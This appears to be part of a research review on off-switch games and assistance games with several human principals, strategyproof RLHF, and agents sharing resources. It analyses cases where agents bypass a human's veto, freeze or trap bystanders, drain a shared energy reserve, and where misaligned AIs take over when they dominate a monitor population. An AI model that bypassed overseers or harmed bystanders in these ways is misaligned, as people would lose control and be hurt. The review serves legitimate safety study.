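Discarding interruptions also conflicts with assistance games, in which an interruption is evidence of what the human wants. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the agent the right reward function, so it has nothing to learn about the objective from being stopped. In an assistance game, if Adam brakes in the snow, Bob's car should learn that people prefer to drive slowly in snow, but not that following closely will stop Adam from braking. The car would need to use the interruption to update its belief about the objective, but exclude it from its estimates of how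 to earn more reward. Neither paper explains how to do this.

### Larger learning systems

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove their results for agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and report no experiments. They note that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into, and suggest that agents that use one should learn more often from experience gathered long after the last interruption.

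Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Several of the experiments described earlier used one of these methods, PPO. Like SARSA, PPO learns from what the agent actually does, so the results for Q-learning may not apply to it.

Planned interruptions may need a different approach. If a warehouse shuts its robots down at 2 a.m. every night, each robot should put down its load beforehand and leave the aisles clear. A safely interruptible robot learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prepare.

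## Several humans with different preferences

The assistance games described so far have only one human. A household robot or an office heating system usually serves several people, who may want different things. This changes what an agent can learn from watching them, and what it can conclude when one of them tells it to stop.

### The multi-principal assistance game

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to N humans, each with her own reward function, which the agent cannot see. A welfare function combines these rewards into a single objective for the agent, such as their sum or the reward of the worst-off person. The paper uses the sum. In the version studied, each human first demonstrates what she wants by doing the task herself, and then the agent acts.

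With one human, both players have the same payoff, so she has no reason to mislead the agent. With several, the agent maximises the sum of their rewards while each human cares only about her own, so a human may do better by misrepresenting her preferences.

For example, suppose Ann likes an office at 19 degrees and Ben likes it at 23. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual temperature and the preferred one. The agent watches where each sets the thermostat and chooses the average, which minimizes their total loss if both were honest. If both are honest, the agent chooses 21 degrees and each loses 4. If Ben pretends to like 27, the agent chooses 23, so Ben loses nothing and Ann loses 16.

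Ben chose his setting of 27 by doubling the temperature he wants, 23, and subtracting the 19 that Ann showed. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a similar rule works against a widely used family of learning methods that look for behaviour matching the average features of the demonstrations. A computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty does not protect the agent from being misled.

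Whether a person benefits from lying about her preferences depends on what the other people prefer. In an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two humans on a grid of 30 squares with three features. The second human valued the first two features. She did best by being honest if the first human valued only the first feature, but not if he valued only the third.

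### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

A different way of combining the demonstrations might seem to solve this. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that the options are very limited. His theorem applies to any rule for making a collective choice that meets three conditions:

- Each person has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for her whatever the others do.
- The rule does not use chance.
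- People may have any preferences over the possible outcomes.

Such a rule either allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide.

Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance in 1978. If everyone has a dominant strategy, the rule must be a lottery over rules of two kinds. One kind allows only two outcomes, and the other lets one person choose from a fixed set of lotteries. (The theorem considers only strategies that stay dominant if preferences change slightly.)

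One such rule is to draw a name and follow that person's demonstration. Nobody gains by lying, but the agent may miss a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with three options, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle option is worth 0.8 in total, but drawing a name never selects it because it is nobody's favourite, so the total is always 0.6.

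One way to avoid the problem is to relax the third condition. If each person has one favourite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it, the agent can choose the median favourite. With favourites of 19, 21 and 23, the person who likes 23 cannot raise the median by claiming to like 27. Another way is for the agent to charge people for the losses that their reports impose on others. Fickinger and colleagues rule out both approaches for their setting. They do not want money to pass between the people and the agent, and reward functions for real tasks may have several peaks.

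### When misleading the agent costs too much

Their own solution relies on the fact that a demonstration often has consequences for the person who gives it. To convince the agent that he likes 27 degrees, Ben may have to work at 27 degrees for a while. Let λ be how much he cares about this period compared with the period when the agent is in charge. (The paper calls this weight β.) If Ann is honest, Ben's best setting is

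23 + 4 / (1 + 4λ).

He exaggerates by 4 degrees if λ is 0, by 0.8 if λ is 1 and by about 0.2 if λ is 5. He never becomes completely honest, because the penalty for a very small lie is close to zero. But if the thermostat moves in whole degrees, the smallest possible lie is one degree, and he is honest once λ is above 1.75.

Fickinger and colleagues give a general condition for honesty. If M is the most a person can get from the agent's behaviour, and g is the smallest amount she can lose by giving a demonstration other than her best one, then she demonstrates honestly under every rule when λ > M/g, because a lie would gain her at most M and lose her at least λ × g. If she has several equally good demonstrations, she may still choose among them strategically.

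The paper defines M and g for a single step, which is correct only for one-step tasks. In a task with two steps, each worth 0 or 1, a lie that loses 1 in the demonstration could gain 2 from the agent, so a λ of 1.5 would not keep her honest even though M/g is 1. In longer tasks, both quantities have to refer to the total payoff.

The earlier paper develops the same idea in a *bandit* game. Several people choose from the same list of options. Each person knows what every option is worth to her, and her values add up to 1. The agent sees people's choices but not their values. After everyone has had the same number of turns, the agent makes one choice, aiming for the highest sum of payoffs.

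Suppose the agent counts the option each person chose most often as that person's vote and picks the option with the most votes. Ann's favourite is worth 0.6 to her and her second choice 0.4. With seven turns, she has to avoid her favourite at least four times to change her vote, so she loses at least 0.8. She can gain at most 0.6 from the agent's choice, so she votes honestly. In general, Fickinger and colleagues show that people are honest if the number of turns is more than twice the value of the favourite divided by its lead over the next option. Here that threshold is 2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 6. This argument assumes that the others do not react to her choices.

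People therefore have to do much of the work themselves, which limits how useful the agent can be. If the agent acted 100 times instead of once, Ann could gain up to 60 by misleading it, and she would need more than 600 turns. Fickinger and colleagues call a game "collegial" if the humans get a large enough share of the reward through their own actions. In their grid simulation, the second human became honest only when she gave her own demonstration about 100 times as much weight as the agent's behaviour, and total welfare then rose significantly.

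A smaller loss from lying still prevents some lies. Suppose Ann and two other people vote on three options, and the agent breaks ties at random. Ann values the options at a, b and c, in descending order, and these values add up to 1. A lie can help her only if one of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. An honest vote then leads to a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while voting for her second choice secures b. If votes have no other consequences, she lies when b is above 1/3, which holds for one third of all possible preferences. If she also receives the value of whatever she votes for, she loses a − b by lying, and she lies for only one ninth of possible preferences. For example, with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, she would lie in the first case but not in the second.

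Fickinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where they would have faced consequences for such comments.

### Sharing control to learn more than favourites

Even honest demonstrations may show only what each person likes best. An agent that learns from one perfectly rational human can copy her favourite without losing anything. When it learns from the two people who value the middle option at 0.4, it never sees either of them choose that compromise, so it loses 0.2 every time it acts.

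Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a mechanism in which the agent and the humans share control. With M options, it runs for up to M rounds:

1. In each round, every person chooses an option. The agent carries it out only if she has not chosen it before.
2. A new choice in round t gives that option 1/t points.
3. After each round, the agent may stop and pick an option at random. The chance of this is 1 − 2^(−1/M), so it gets through all M rounds exactly half the time.
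4. If it does, it draws the final option with probabilities proportional to the points.

Repeating a choice brings no reward and people prefer earlier rewards, so each person chooses options in order from best to worst, and the agent learns everyone's full ranking. The final draw also gives people no reason to lie, because it is equivalent to picking a person at random and then picking an option from her ranking, with higher-ranked options more likely. This is one of the rules that Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows.

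The mechanism guarantees that, even in the worst case, the best possible welfare divided by the mechanism's average welfare grows no faster than √(M log M). Suppose there are 100 options, and everyone values the same one at 1 and the rest at 0. The mechanism picks that option about 10% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice and 100% for a simple vote. In the example with three options, the mechanism chooses the compromise 30% of the time, slightly less than a random choice would. The bound protects against very bad results when there are many options, but an agent could often do much better.

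### Strategic feedback in training

People who help train language models can face similar incentives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to estimate a reward function. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse what happens if some of the people comparing answers misreport their preferences to influence the final model.

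The paper shows that two existing methods for learning from people who disagree give those people a reason to lie. With one of the methods, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, this person disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating her opinion about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any training method that removes every incentive to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare for k people. With ten people, that is 10%, however much data they provide. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and applies a theorem closely related to Gibbard's. The method must either follow one person, whose wishes may be the opposite of everyone else's, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless.

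Their alternative allows a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each person values each feature, takes the median for every feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person makes. The result also approaches the best possible welfare as the number of people grows, provided the number of comparisons per person grows faster than the square of the number of people.

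This works only if the model can adjust every feature independently. If longer answers are always more accurate, for example, the model cannot combine the median preference for length with the median preference for accuracy. The comparisons must also cover the possible behaviours well, including ones that would never be optimal.

### Principals with different beliefs

People can also disagree about facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) study how an agent should serve two principals whose beliefs and preferences both differ. Both papers look for *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other.

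If the principals have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. Critch and Russell show that this fails when the principals' beliefs differ.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, although neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy, which works like a bet. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them 27, because it will either cut every cake in half or favour the same person whatever the colour.

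The general rule is to choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each principal originally gave to what the agent has since observed. The agent calculates each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs. Suppose the starting weights are equal, so we can leave them out, and the cake is red. Then giving it all to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

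The rule works like Bayesian updating. Critch and Russell imagine that a hidden coin toss has decided which of Alice and Bob has both the correct beliefs about the world and the right utility to pursue. Each observation changes the probabilities of the two cases, and the agent's priorities change with them.

Alice and Bob prefer the bet only if they disagree enough. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each, so they would rather share. But small disagreements add up over time. If Alice gives each of ten observations a probability of 60% and Bob gives each 40%, her weight relative to his rises by a factor of about 58. The agent may then almost ignore what Bob wants because he was wrong about the facts.

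Bob would accept this in advance only if the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence that she has not, she should learn from him instead of betting against him. The agreement must also give each principal at least as much as they could get without it, or the principals may obtain separate agents that compete with each other. Pareto optimality does not guarantee this because, as Critch points out, a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal. Like the people in the office, the principals may also misreport their beliefs or preferences to get a better deal.

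The result also leaves out what the principals do once the agent is running, which Critch and Russell say later models should include. Suppose Bob can switch the robot off if he sees a red cake, Alice can do so if she sees a green one, and they then cut the cake by hand. Each would get 20 instead of an expected 27, so both would be better off giving up their switches beforehand.

### Who may press the switch

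Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never does worse by waiting for one rational human to decide, if it shares that human's utility. With two humans, this may not be true, even if neither makes mistakes.

In an invented example, an agent proposes to rearrange a kitchen that Ann and Ben share. It believes that the value of the change to each of them has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the two values are independent. It aims to maximise the sum of the two values. Ann and Ben can each stop the change, and each does so whenever it would be bad for them personally.

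Acting without asking is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the agent waits, it goes ahead only if both Ann and Ben approve. Each approves 69.1% of the time, and each one's value, counted as 0 when that person refuses, averages 0.698. Waiting is therefore worth 2 × 0.698 × 0.691 = 0.965, which is less than 1, so the agent acts without asking.

Ann vetoes a change that is bad for her even if it would benefit the pair overall. One of them refuses and the other approves about 43% of the time, when the change is worth an average of 0.37 to the pair. Both refuse about 10% of the time, when it is worth an average of −1.28. Averaged over all proposed changes, split decisions therefore block a benefit of 0.157, while joint refusals prevent a harm of only 0.122.

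The value of waiting depends on who can stop the agent:

| What it takes to stop the agent | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Either person refuses | 0.965 |
| Ann refuses, and Ben has no say | 1.04 |
| Both refuse | 1.12 |
| The sum of their values is negative | 1.20 |

The agent waits in every case except the first. A veto based on the sum is the most valuable because it settles exactly what the agent is unsure about, so the single-human theorem applies again. Someone who knows both people's interests and cares about them equally could hold such a veto. If Ann and Ben report their own values instead, they have the usual reason to exaggerate. For example, if the change is worth −1 to Ann and 2 to Ben, she could stop it by claiming −3. Payments could prevent this by charging her the 2 that Ben would lose, since stopping the change would save her only 1.

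The problem also shrinks if people's interests are similar. If the change were always worth the same to both people, a veto by either would be worth 1.40 to the agent, because each would be deciding for both.

More people make the problem worse. If five people with the same independent values can each stop the agent, acting is worth 2.5 and waiting only about 0.8. Giving the switch to one person helps only in a very small group. With three people and one switch, acting is worth 1.5 and waiting about 1.39, so the agent bypasses the person with the switch. *The Veto Variable* describes a similar conflict in which a small group oversees an agent that serves a whole population. The overseers' interests are a small part of the total, so the agent's own objective can count against their veto. This can happen even if the objective is correct, which is supposed to be the safe case.

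Designers may still prefer an agent that accepts either person's veto. In the kitchen example, accepting vetoes reduces the expected total by only 0.035 if the agent's beliefs are right. The agent would wait anyway if it believed that the average value to each person was below about 0.44. If the true average is 0.4 but the agent estimates it at 0.5, it bypasses Ann and Ben when waiting would have been better for them.

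Recent work has not settled who should control the off switch. Agrawal and colleagues leave off-switch games with several principals to future research. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, notes that a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and a user may all have a claim on the same agent. It describes a corrigible agent as one that defers to legitimate principals, and says that deciding whose interests come first is partly a governance question that technical methods alone cannot answer.

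## Agents that draw on shared resources

Agents that work for different people may depend on the same computers, meeting rooms or electricity, so when one agent uses more, less is left for the rest. Deference to humans limits the resulting damage in only some cases, depending on whether the agents share an objective and whether the scarce resource is something they use in their work or the attention of the people who supervise them.

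### Agents with one objective that slow each other down

Suppose two agents run jobs for the same human on one computer. Running both jobs at once slows them down and reduces their combined value to her from u₁ + u₂ to u₁ + u₂ − 0.3. By the marginal contribution principle of Agrawal and colleagues, an agent should value its own job at 0.3 less when its partner acts. The table applies their threshold with σ = β = 1, but the calculation is not theirs.

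| Agent's mean | Choice when alone | Choice if the other agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | wait | off |
| 0 | wait | wait |
| 0.7 | act | wait |
| 0.9 | act | act |

An agent usually waits when its mean is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the other agent acts, this range shifts to between −0.2 and 0.8, so congestion makes a confident agent more willing to ask and a doubtful agent less willing. In that case, an agent with a mean of −0.4 abandons a job that the human might have approved, but it does not run anything without her. If both agents have a mean of 0.7, both acting is worth 1.10, and either could raise this to 1.13 by waiting.

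The range moves further as more agents act. If every pair of running jobs loses 0.3, an agent with a mean of 0.7 acts when alone, waits when one, two or three others act, and switches itself off when five do.

A slowdown can also be proportional. If running both jobs reduces the value of each by a fifth, an agent's marginal contribution is 0.8u₁ − 0.2u₂, where u₁ is the value of its own job and u₂ is the value of the other. If the agent expects the other job to be worth 1, it waits when its mean estimate for its own job is between −0.175 and 0.675. If it expects the other job to be worth −1, the range is −0.675 to 0.175. An agent with a mean estimate of 0.4 would therefore wait in the first case and act in the second, because its own job would slow down one that it considers harmful. The advertising agents launched their campaigns for a similar reason.

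Agents with the same objective and beliefs can use a schedule to solve most problems that come from sharing resources, because none of them gains by breaking the schedule that is best for the human.

### Agents that serve different humans

A schedule is harder to keep when the agents have different objectives. In a hypothetical example, Ann and Ben each have an agent that can draw on a common supply. Each draw adds 3 to the payoff of the agent's own human and subtracts 2 from both Ann's and Ben's payoffs.

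| Ann, Ben | Ben's agent draws | Ben's agent does not draw |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's agent draws** | −1, −1 | 1, −2 |
| **Ann's agent does not draw** | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A draw by Ann's agent raises her payoff by 1 whatever Ben's agent does, so she approves it if her agent asks. Ben approves his agent's draw for the same reason. Both end at −1, although both would have 0 if neither agent drew. The agents deferred perfectly, and both humans judged correctly what a draw was worth to them. The supply is still overused because Ann's agent learns nothing from her approval about the 2 that Ben loses.

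The off-switch theorem still holds here, because each agent does as well as possible for its own human by waiting. Suppose a draw brings either 3 or 1, with equal probability, and only the agent's own human knows which. Drawing without asking is worth 0 to her on average, after her own loss of 2. Waiting is worth 0.5, because she stops the draws that bring only 1. Both agents therefore strictly prefer to wait, and each human ends at −0.5 on average. This is better than the −2 they would get if both agents always drew, but worse than the 0 they would get if neither did.

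The remaining loss comes from draws that help one person but hurt the pair overall. Ann approves any draw that brings her more than 2, but a draw benefits the pair only if it brings her more than 4. The gap widens in a larger group. If the same total harm of 4 falls equally on ten people, each approves any draw that brings them more than 0.4.

Repetition can help Ann and Ben keep an agreement not to draw. If they can see each other's draws, each can threaten to respond to a breach by drawing in every later round. Whoever breaks the agreement gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later round, and so ends up no better off if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. This threat is much weaker in a large group of agents that cannot identify each other.

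### Bystanders without an agent

Some of the people affected may have no agent of their own. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps one user while a bystander pursues her own goals nearby. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet.

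One measure of harm to a person is the loss of her *empowerment*, which is the mutual information between her actions and the state of the world a few steps later. If she is equally likely to make any of four moves, and each takes her to a different square, her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block every move, it is 0. An assistant disempowers a bystander if her total empowerment over a run is lower than it would be with an assistant that moves at random.

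Their theorem compares the bystander's losses with her gains. Suppose the assistant makes ten more moves that help the user at the bystander's expense than the random assistant does, and each of those ten reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5. If everything else the assistant does gives her back less than 5, she loses overall. The theorem does not show how often an assistant will choose such moves, so Yang and colleagues measured this in simulation.

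The experiment used 400 small generated grids, 100 for each of four levels of ability, in which boxes can block people's way. One assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach her goal. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
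| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

When assistants could freeze the bystander, the one trained on the user's goal did so whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as interference. The assistant trained on the user's empowerment already modeled her movements as random, so it had less reason to freeze her. In other layouts, assistants blocked a passage, stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or left her trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

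The extreme figures are more informative than those near 50%. The paper's definition counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could still cause a drop in about half of the layouts by chance. The simulated bystander also never adapts to the assistant.

Nobody in these grids approves or stops the assistant's moves. Requiring the user's approval might change little, since most of the harmful moves either helped her or did not affect her. The bystander could stop the harm if she had an off switch.

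### Language models and an energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models overuse a supply that they will need again. Four copies of one model each managed electricity for one member of an energy community. Each member had a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and used 10 kWh at night, so the four together were short by 11 kWh a night. They could draw on a shared reserve, cut their demand or take electricity from the grid.

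The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it refills fastest. It does not refill once it is empty. The researchers varied only the refill speed. They told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the group's future capacity. The agents could not communicate, and they did not know that a run would last 24 rounds.

The table shows how far the reserve was below half of its capacity, averaged over the run. A gap of 0.5 means the reserve was halfway between that level and empty.

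| Model | Refills up to 13.75 kWh a round | Up to 11 kWh | Up to 10 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the group needed, and overused it when it could not. At the slowest refill rate, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. More reasoning reduced Gemini's gap at that rate from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference for the other two models. The experiment's 180 runs included a check with higher demand and a higher refill rate, in which the models also overused the reserve.

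At the slowest rate, the group could have prevented this by using 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh less per round, or about 0.46 kWh less per member, which is less than 5% of a night's demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what users would do if each cared only about its own supply. Such users preserve the reserve in every condition if they value each round at 95% of the one before, so selfishness alone does not explain the result. At 90%, they produce gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions, similar to the models' gaps. The models therefore behaved like impatient users, although the experiment cannot show whether the cause was impatience, poor planning or a failure to understand how the reserve refills.

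The researchers call the overuse self-defeating, but much of the damage would come after the 24 rounds. Restraint means doing without 1.83 kWh a round, or 44 kWh over the run. The paper treats taking a unit from the grid as twice as bad as cutting demand by a unit, so this is equivalent to taking 22 kWh from the grid. At the slowest rate, the GPT, Gemini and Grok groups took averages of 17, 40 and 28 kWh from the grid, in addition to any demand they cut. For GPT, overuse may have been no worse than restraint during the run. The larger loss would come later, because an empty reserve no longer refills.

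The agents had no human to ask and no off switch, so the experiment tests how models use a shared resource, not whether they defer to humans.

### Hundreds of agents

Larger groups are a harder case because each agent bears less of the harm it causes. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models write strategies for 20-round games. They prompted each model either to put the group first or to be selfish. The model described its strategy in words and then translated it into code, which let the researchers simulate groups of up to 256 agents.

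In one game, agents harvest a stock and can take either a normal share or a double one. The stock refills completely if everyone takes a normal share, but it is permanently depleted if everyone takes a double share while it is full. If only one agent takes a double share from a full stock, it doubles its harvest for that round, whatever the group's size. By the game's formula, the next round's stock is then about 16% smaller in a group of four but only 0.8% smaller in a group of 64.

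The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an instruction. In each generation, users compared their results with those of another user picked at random, and were more likely to copy someone who had done better. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users who put the group first, groups of 4 | Users who put the group first, groups of 64 |
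|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster if enough agents contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Cooperation is more likely to spread in small groups. If half of the users put the group's interests ahead of their own, one in 16 randomly formed groups of four consists entirely of such users, and its success encourages others to copy them. A random group of 64 almost never consists only of cooperators.

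Instructing every agent to put the group first did not always lead to high welfare. With these instructions, Gemini's strategies for the shared stock reached only about 50% of the possible welfare in groups of 64.

Like the energy experiment, this study tests resource use rather than deference, because no agent can ask a human for a decision during a game. Users do control which instructions their agents receive, but selfish instructions spread because users copy the ones that earn higher payoffs. As with Ann and Ben, giving each user more control would not solve the problem. The simulation leaves out communication and reputation, which might help, and its exact results depend on how strongly users respond to differences in payoff.

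### What several AIs would leave for humans

Humans may depend on the resources that AI systems leave them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how humans and AIs divide a fixed amount of resources. In the model, an AI gives humans a share either because it needs what they supply or because it cares about their welfare.

Competition between AIs for human partners raises the human share only up to the fraction of an AI's output that depends on humans, no matter how many AIs compete. If AIs that care nothing for humans can produce 70% of their full output without them, they will offer humans at most 30% of the resources. If they can produce 95% without humans, they will offer at most 5%.

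If all the AIs care about humans to some degree, human welfare becomes a public good among them. Each AI benefits when humans do well, whichever AI provides the resources, so each would rather another AI provided them. Mohseni shows that an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more about humans has already given all it has.

For example, suppose two AIs each hold half of the resources. The first is willing to give until humans have 30% of the total, and the second until they have 20%. The first AI gives 30% and the second gives nothing. Suppose also that the resources are renewed each round and divided between the AIs in proportion to what each kept. The first AI kept 20% and the second kept 50%, so the first starts the next round with only about 29% of the total. It gives all of this, so it has nothing in later rounds, and humans then get only the 20% that the second AI is willing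 to give.

Mohseni proves a general version of this. If any AI with resources cares too little about humans, the human share falls in a finite time to a level that leaves humans no better off than they were before AI, even if another AI is generous.

Penalties could counteract this kind of selection. Suppose aligned AIs leave 20% of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 30% of their resources, the expected loss is 15%, and misaligned AIs still spread. If monitors catch 80% and take half, the expected loss is 40%, and misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the AI population, misaligned AIs take over once they make up more than half of it, because too few reliable monitors remain.

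These results assume that AIs that keep more resources grow faster, which may not be true if developers and customers decide which systems survive. The results for several AIs are about how much the AIs give away, and don't cover whether an AI would wait for a human's decision.

### When human attention is scarce

Agents that wait for an answer use up the time of the people who give it. Willis and colleagues expect many assistants to make decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists the saturation of oversight among the ways systems of agents can fail.

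The off-switch game illustrates how this affects deference. In the earlier case with stakes of +10 and −10, waiting for a rational human is worth 4 more than acting. Suppose many such agents report to one person, and the burden of each question grows with the number she has to answer. With n questions, each burdens her by 0.1n, so the total burden is 0.1n².

| Agents already asking | Burden added by one more question | Net gain from asking it |
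|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 19 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 4.1 | −0.1 |

If 100 agents all share her objective, 20 ask and the other 80 act on their own, though each of the 80 would have asked if it had been her only agent. The 20 questions improve the total by 80 and burden her by 40, for a net gain of 40.

The opposite problem arises if the agents belong to different teams that share one reviewer. Each team may count only the burden of its own question, 0.1n, and ignore the delay it causes for the others. Agents then keep asking until there are 40 questions. These improve the decisions by 160 but create a burden of 160, so the teams are no better off than if nobody had asked. The teams overuse the reviewer's attention, just as Ann and Ben overused their shared supply.

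Overload can also make the human less accurate. Suppose this is the only harm from asking, and each question raises her error rate on all questions by 2 percentage points. Agents that each consider only their own case would keep asking until there are nearly 20 questions, while agents that also count the effect on each other's cases would stop at 10.

Benavoli and colleagues' signalling game and the Oversight Game each have only one agent, so their penalties do not capture this crowding.

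Ideally, the agents with the most doubt would ask and the confident ones would not. Making it more burdensome to ask has this effect, because the agents that expect to gain least from asking stop first. But an agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it should ask if its objective is wrong. Carey's agent with the sign error is certain that the risky option is good, so it would be among the first to stop asking.

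### Quotas, charges and joint approval

A quota limits how much of the shared resource each agent may use. In the example of Ann and Ben, a quota of zero would restore both to 0. It would also block an occasional draw that gave one of them 9 and did a total harm of 4, for a net gain of 5 to the pair.

Quotas also have to change with the state of the resource. In the energy experiment, a fixed group quota of 9.17 kWh a round equals the maximum refill at the slowest setting. If the reserve fell to 25 kWh, it would refill by only 8.9 kWh a round, and the same quota would keep draining it. A safer quota would shrink as the reserve fell.

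When the shared resource is human attention, a limit of 20 gives the right number of questions in the example above, but it does not ensure that the most uncertain agents ask them.

A charge for the harm to others is more flexible. If Ann has to pay 2 whenever her agent draws, she refuses a draw that brings 3, which would leave her with −1, but approves one that brings 9, which leaves her with 5. Her agent can now get the missing information from her decision. A designer could also build the charge into the agent's objective, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest in general terms. In this example, Ann's agent stops making the harmful draws once it gives Ben's losses more than half the weight it gives Ann's.

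It is difficult to decide how much weight the assistant should give to its effects on bystanders. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest weighting, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one improved the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to choose the weights, and that the assistant needs to know what each bystander can do.

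Charging for questions is riskier than charging for draws. In the shared reviewer example, an extra charge of about 2 per question would reduce the number of questions from 40 to 20. The same charge on a quiet day would lead agents to act without asking even though the reviewer had time to answer.

Joint approval would require both Ann and Ben to agree to each draw. Ben would refuse the draws that bring Ann only 3, but also one that brings her 9, since he loses 2 either way. The same problem arises when two people with different preferences each have a veto over one agent. Ann could offer Ben part of her gain, but they would then have to bargain over every draw.

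Joint approval also takes more of people's attention. If ten people each have an agent and everyone must approve every draw, one draw per agent requires 100 decisions instead of ten. People could instead approve general rules for their agents, which fits Willis and colleagues' view that users will mostly oversee policies rather than single actions. Neither language-model study tested any of these remedies.

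Who can impose a remedy depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. An organisation that runs every agent can set quotas or charges by itself. Organisations that share a platform have to agree on the rules, and none can enforce its own on the rest. The open internet has no central authority, so an organisation can restrain its own agents but cannot stop others from using the resources those agents leave unused.
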